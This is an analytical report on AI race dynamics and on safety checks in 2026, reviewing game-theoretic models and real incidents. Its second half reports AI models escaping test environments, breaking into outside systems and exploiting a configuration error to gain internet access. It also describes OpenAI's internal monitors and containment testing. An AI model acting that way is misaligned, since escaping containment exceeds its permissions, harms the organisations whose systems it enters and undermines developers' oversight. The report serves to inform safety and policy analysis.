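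By contrast, sharing the winnings can increase safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, so losing matters less. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and the firms value a donation at 80% of what the money would be worth to the winner. In the first example above, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Bova and colleagues find that firms would often gain by joining the scheme. Between states, the same promise would face the commitment problem, because a state that had won the race might be strong enough to keep everything.

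### Is it safer if rivals know where they stand?

Armstrong and colleagues also examined how the risk changes with what teams know about capabilities. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and 2 and two teams have the maximum enmity of 1, their formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when everyone's capability is public. The chance is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and zero when no team knows any capability, including its own. They therefore warn that more information can increase the danger.

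The warning does not hold everywhere in the paper's model. If capabilities vary only between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private information. With private information, the teams that take big risks are those that know they are weak, while with public information the danger comes from two teams discovering that they are close in capability.

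In the original model, the team with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so the other team sometimes wins. They use a number m, which they call decisiveness, to set how much a lead counts. The leading team's odds of winning are e^(mk) to 1, where k is its lead in performance and e is about 2.72. A team that leads by 0.2 wins 77% of the time when m = 6 and 98% of the time when m = 20.

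Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. In the paper's main example, with enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, it is safer for rivals to know how their capabilities compare, because states that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close gain little by reducing safety.

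Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile gap, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force without proving its claims, and the United States built faster because it believed it was behind. They also cite the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942, American officials could forecast how long a bomb would take. They later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, though his colleagues' calculations had made that look very unlikely. The ongoing war with Japan could explain that haste even if decisiveness hadn't changed, so these cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

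Published comparisons, such as those by the American and British testing bodies, should make the race safer if luck and copying matter a great deal in AI. But they could make a close race more reckless if both governments believe that the first to reach some milestone will win everything.

### Laggards who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reached almost the opposite conclusion about catching up. It models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can use a version of the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it safely.

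A simplified example shows why the laggard may be the reckless one. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose to a safe rival if it waits. It could instead deploy a poorly tested system that has a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If neither happens, the safe rival wins. On the scale used above, the gamble is worth 0.3 + 0.5(1 − e), and waiting is worth 1 − e. The laggard gambles if enmity (e) is above 0.4. A weaker laggard, whose system has only a 5% chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, gambles only if enmity is above 0.8.

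The danger is greatest when the laggard is hostile and not far behind. If it draws level, it has a fair chance of winning without gambling on a risky technology, so the risk can fall. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard uses such a technology only if it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues predicted.

This matters for American policy because China is only months behind and relations are poor. Export controls that keep China a little behind but still in the race might hold it in the position where gambling is most attractive. Controls that put it far behind would avoid this but make the shift in power larger.

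In the same model, making a technology safer can increase the total danger, because states become more willing to use it early. In one example, with enmity of 0.3, the leader and the laggard both hold back if their most powerful versions have more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster with each use, but both use them immediately if the chance is below about 17%. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore do more harm than good, though further reductions help.

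### Waiting for safety to catch up

Other models are about whether rivals could stop or slow down together. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that each develop at full speed until they decide to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has got, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm has a reason to continue as long as another month of work would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the percentage chance of a disaster that month.

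If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in time to avoid the worst outcome. Neither goes past the point at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop too. A firm that reaches this point can safely stop first, because its rival will see it stop and do the same.

Hidden progress undermines that reasoning. If news of a stop takes too long to arrive, a firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that keeps going. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. Quick detection rules out that equilibrium, but each firm would then prefer the other to stop first.

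Whether firms stop racing depends on trust as much as on monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm assigns some probability that its rival is a type that never stops. If that probability is high, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or never stop. Better monitoring can then initially make firms less willing to stop first, because it lets each wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is fast enough.

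The second model, which Fudenberg and Koh published in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than development at full speed. There is no risk of disaster until the most advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or pace themselves so that capability and safety advance together.

Surprisingly, a low risk of disaster makes racing unavoidable. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit grows at rate 2 with its own capability and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half of full speed. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so a promise to pace would not last. Between 0.5 and 1, each firm does what it expects its rival to do. Above 1, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing does not.

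In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on the size of its lead. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the example's other values, a leader that is level with safety will let a follower catch up if the gap is below about 0.29, where 1 is what a firm gains in one period at full speed. If the gap is wider, the leader races on, because waiting would mean giving up too valuable a lead. This reverses Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a longer lead gives the leader room to be careful.

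Firms also keep their newest models to themselves for a while. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, a developer that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers, pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to about 0.6 periods. That limit falls to about 0.2 if the disaster rate is 0.7 instead of 0.9. Earlier disclosure of internal capabilities would therefore help most where the danger looks moderate. The model assumes that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it. That is too optimistic, since an OpenAI model got into an Australian government service during an internal exercise.

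Both papers are about companies that care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China, but a government would count the lives lost in a disaster, which should make it more willing to slow down. It might also value a lead for reasons other than profit.

### How large could the effect be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the difference between racing and a common rule. His model covers a "takeoff period" from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable. Every lab devotes 5% to safety research, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

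| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, early arrival counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, early arrival counts twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
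| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, labs go faster when racing because each takes into account only a third of the extra danger it creates, and because arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. At the racing speed, each lab would refuse a month's delay that cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 74%, although the labs would accept that delay under a common rule.

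Gan estimates how much of the gap between racing and the common rule comes from competition for the prize. Removing that competition first closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, competition accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%, but the wide range means that neither competition nor labs' failure to count all the danger explains much of the gap without the other.

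The figures of 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments, not measurements. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability, and he chooses the strength of the competition to fit that assumption, so the model can't show that competition causes labs to work at that speed. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would fit his assumption. The model does show that a modest difference in each lab's incentives can produce a large difference in speed.

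It also suggests that safety work alone is a weak remedy. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing labs would raise the share they devote to capability from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, a much smaller drop than under a common rule on speed. A lab that slowed down alone would also achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown.

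### What people did in an experimental race

Evidence about real behaviour is scarce. The closest experiment builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers copy the most successful strategy. A developer that ignores safety moves faster but may itself suffer a setback. If the final prize is close and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour spreads whenever the risk of a setback is below 78%. But whenever that risk is above 33%, the developers would do better if all of them were safe. If the prize is far away, the income earned along the way matters more, and safe behaviour usually wins.

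Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar race online in pairs. Each person acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players earned points in every round as well:

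| Player's choice | Points if the rival plays Safe | Points if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe.

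Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players in the 90% group were no safer than those in the 60% group, and players who favored risk in a separate test did not play Unsafe significantly more often.

The design may partly explain the first result, because even the harshest treatment, the 90% group, rewarded a little unsafe play. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the race and, in the 90% group, faces only a 10% risk of a setback, which raises the player's expected score to about 99.

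The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind causes unsafe behaviour, is weaker than the evidence that unsafe behaviour is contagious. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way.

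The experiment also can't measure how much rivalry itself matters, because every participant had a rival. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster in the theoretical models harms both sides. The participants were members of the public playing for a few minutes, not laboratory directors who answer to engineers and regulators. For governments, the experiment suggests only that a developer that visibly cuts corners may lead others to do the same, even if the balance of capability hasn't changed.

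### When a warning speeds up a rival

A developer that finds a danger has a reason to publish it, so that others can protect themselves. But a rival may also learn from the warning that the developer has made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem, using the announcement of Claude Mythos as an example.

In his model, a laboratory that has evidence of a danger can warn the public or stay silent. Advanced laboratories are more likely to find such evidence. A warning therefore gives a rival a reason to be careful, because it confirms that the technology is dangerous, and a reason to hurry, because it suggests that the laboratory is well ahead. The rival speeds up only if the reason to hurry is stronger and it still has a chance of catching up. Advanced laboratories know this and have more to lose, so they stay silent more often.

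Suppose that 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and that a rival will speed up only if it thinks a warning is at least 50% likely to have come from one. Suppose also that a laboratory gains 1 from issuing a warning, but that if the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after a quarter of warnings. If it sped up after every warning, too few advanced laboratories would issue warnings to make speeding up worthwhile.

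If a government doubles the benefit of issuing a warning by rewarding it, laboratories issue twice as many. But the rival now speeds up after half of the warnings instead of a quarter, so it speeds up four times as often. The mix of laboratories that give warnings does not change. An official who looked only at the number and quality of warnings would think the policy was a success and miss that the rival was speeding up more often.

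This doesn't mean that warnings are harmful. If a laboratory's only benefit from a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its decision to warn is good evidence that the warning lowers the overall risk, because it would otherwise have stayed silent. Rewards remove that assurance, because a laboratory may then issue a warning for the money. Ding finds that some reward can still reduce accidents if laboratories have little to lose from an accident themselves, but a reward above a certain size does more harm than good. Adding a confidential channel for some reports makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

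The Mythos announcement doesn't fit the model exactly, because Anthropic published test results as well as a warning, which told its rivals directly how capable Mythos was. Ding says that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Better evidence exists that news of progress can prompt a rival to act. OpenAI reported that it had started work on the famous Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In China, 360 presented Tulongfeng eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement and called it an answer to Mythos, though it may have begun the work earlier.

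The December statement about weaknesses in encryption posed the same problem in a purer form, because it gave rivals the news without the method.

### Why the models disagree

The predictions below differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about who can win and what each side can see. The assumption that the more capable side always wins is hard to defend for AI, where rivals copy each other within months. That weakens the case for expecting danger only when the capability gap closes. None of these models has been fitted to data on how much developers spend on safety. Several don't include a shift in capability, so their predictions come from changing the size of the gap or another input.

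| Model | Prediction for a sudden shift | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More danger if the laggard catches up, less if the leader pulls away | The better score always wins, and both sides know the gap |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Less danger if the shift reveals a wide gap, more if it reveals a narrow one | Luck can decide the race, but a lead improves the odds |
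| Stafford and colleagues | Less danger if a capable, hostile laggard catches up | States can wait and learn, and a laggard can win by gambling |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | A longer race if the shift makes it harder to see or trust that a rival has stopped | Stopping is permanent and ends the danger |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | At moderate risk, a leader with a much longer lead may refuse to slow down | Danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety research |
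| Gan | Faster development if the shift makes arriving first more valuable | Labs are evenly matched and share the danger |
| Han and colleagues | More unsafe work if the final prize suddenly looks close | Developers copy whatever pays best |
| Ding | A warning about a new danger can make a rival speed up | Advanced projects find more dangers, and the rival can still catch up |

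## Did safety checks come before deployment in 2026?

In 2026 the leading AI companies usually tested a new model before releasing it to the public. But several serious accidents happened during training or internal tests, when companies had fewer safeguards in place. OpenAI stopped work twice to strengthen those safeguards, each time after one of its models had got past them.

### OpenAI's pauses

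In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. By 7 August, OpenAI had early evidence that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

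For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards) on the models it planned to release next. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Shepparton News called this unusual for a company that had sped up its vetting of new models as competition grew.

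During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems for investigation. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, capacity that OpenAI could otherwise have used for research.

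The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. The barrier had failed again, and monitors had detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a check before public release changing the decision. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

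OpenAI set its own safety standard and judged whether its models met it. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders, who also have to raise money and sell products, approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees those leaders. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

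OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. A model and its safeguards must now pass one safety review before employees use it outside the research environment and another before public release. Research models train without live internet access, while teams of other models test the barriers by trying to escape. In November four outside organisations began assessing models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI also wants written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

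### Anthropic and METR's review

Anthropic did not join the August pause, arguing that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of September, though, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

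METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

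If the risk is low because capability is limited, that conclusion has to be checked again for every stronger model. METR's review appeared about three months after the period it assessed. An outside review with that delay can improve the next model's safeguards but can't serve as a check before release.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights twelve days later. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

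Users can strip the filters from an open-weight model, so removing material from its training data is a sensible precaution, although users can still train the model further on what was removed. Moonshot took this precaution and decided that it was enough. In December, when Moonshot could no longer withdraw the weights, AISI found that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

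| Decision | What was at issue | Timing | Who decided | Rivalry as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Containment and monitoring | After a breach, before more training | OpenAI | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's internet access | After the incident, before more training | OpenAI | OpenAI later mentioned a competitive cost |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Before public release | OpenAI | None in Jain's statement |
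| Filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data | Hacking ability | Before release of the weights | Moonshot | None reported |
| Anthropic's July risk assessment | Harm from misaligned models | METR's review came in October | Anthropic | None reported |

### When companies cite their competitors

None of these companies publicly said it had skipped a check because of a rival. They have discussed competition more openly in their general policies. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

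In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training a model if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for one company to keep such a commitment while its competitors raced ahead. Those competitors include OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese companies.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has treated competition as a reason for common rules. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with rival labs. On 30 November the company proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety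 checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence developers would need to pass it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord has four requirements, which Mascellino sets out:

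- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

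The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. Legislation is mentioned only as a possibility for later. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

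None of the four requirements makes a company finish testing a model before releasing it. In 2023, companies pledged internal and external security testing before release, first in a July round of commitments and then in the round announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Of the six companies in the new accord, only xAI had not made that pledge. The accord improves on the pledge by covering training, where the accidents of 2026 happened.

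The accord also leaves companies free to develop as fast as they like. In Gan's model, if audits made safety research more productive, such companies would respond to the lower risk by speeding up, which would cancel 26 to 34% of the benefit but leave the rest.

### Rules on testing before release

The American vetting scheme that Trump ordered in June is voluntary. By August, officials had briefed a few companies on a framework for it. Reports suggested that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed a national security risk. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risk". A scheme limited to closed models would not cover American open-weight models.

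California's binding law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and disclose their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. They do not have to pass a government test.

China's rules are stricter in form. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Technical requirements published in 2024 list 31 risks and require a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. But most of the risks concern content, such as calls to overthrow the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also apply to services for the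 public in mainland China, so they don't clearly cover weights published for people elsewhere to download.

China requires a test that mostly does not cover the danger raised by Mythos, while the United States has a test designed for that danger but leaves it voluntary.

### China as an argument against regulation

American officials and companies often give competition with China as a reason to avoid or weaken rules. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state laws. Later that year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing the race to China, but the Senate removed it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and described the country as racing its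 adversaries for supremacy in AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson used the same argument against emergency legislation in September 2026.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

One assumption is that a lead gained by deregulating will last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The American lead is short, but a government would still value it if it thought the first country to reach some milestone would win everything.

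Another assumption is that rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation. A carmaker can recover from a few months' delay more easily than an AI company whose lead is only a few months long. If OpenAI's two pauses had delayed its releases day for day, they would have used up about 25 days, or just over a quarter, of the 93-day American lead over Chinese open-weight models. The real delay is uncertain because some work continued during the pauses and some stayed on hold after them.

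The last assumption is that deregulation makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks deregulation would leave it more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control. The accidents of 2026 support the concern about control, since American models broke into American and allied systems without help from a rival.

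Abiri's argument is weaker for dangers from the other country. Strict American testing would not have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro off the internet. In Gan's model, acting alone is worthwhile but no substitute for an agreement. If one of three labs almost stops capability research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

### Military AI

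A January 2023 Pentagon directive required realistic testing of autonomous weapons before troops used them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, cited efficiency when he roughly halved the staff of the office that oversees such testing for all major weapons. In January 2026 he told the armed forces to treat military AI as a race, and to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove.

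This is the most explicit case of an American official putting speed ahead of checks because of a race. It doesn't show that any particular system went into use untested, and the Pentagon publishes too little about how it tests AI to tell.

### Why these cases can't show what rivalry caused

OpenAI had many reasons to act as it did in August and September. Its models had broken into other organisations' computers, employees were resigning, and it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. It was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, and Altman said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". It also faced legal risk. In November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, EconoTimes reports.

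The timing doesn't show how competition affected OpenAI's caution either. Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July, and OpenAI slowed down in August, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts. But the Hugging Face breach also happened in July and may explain the slowdown. Without competition, OpenAI might have paused for longer, or might not have built such a capable model so soon.

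The reasons companies give are also weak evidence. A company may mention China because it dislikes regulation, or say nothing because it cut its testing short. Outsiders mostly learn about the checks that companies choose to announce, so companies probably look more careful in the record than they were.

A stronger comparison would measure how testing changes after a rival's surprise release. Researchers would need to know how long each company tested each model, what faults it found and which ones it left unrepaired. They could then compare products that compete with the new model against products that don't. Suppose average testing time falls from 40 days to 25 for the competing products and from 40 to 35 for the others. The rival's release would then account for about 10 of the 15 days lost, if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Comparing surprise releases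 by Chinese companies with equally strong American ones would show whether foreign rivalry matters more than competition at home.

Figures from one release would not be enough, because an accident in the same month could distort them, as the Hugging Face breach would have done in July. Companies don't publish these figures, but the outside auditors in the White House accord could collect them, and California's lawsuit may bring some of OpenAI's records into court.
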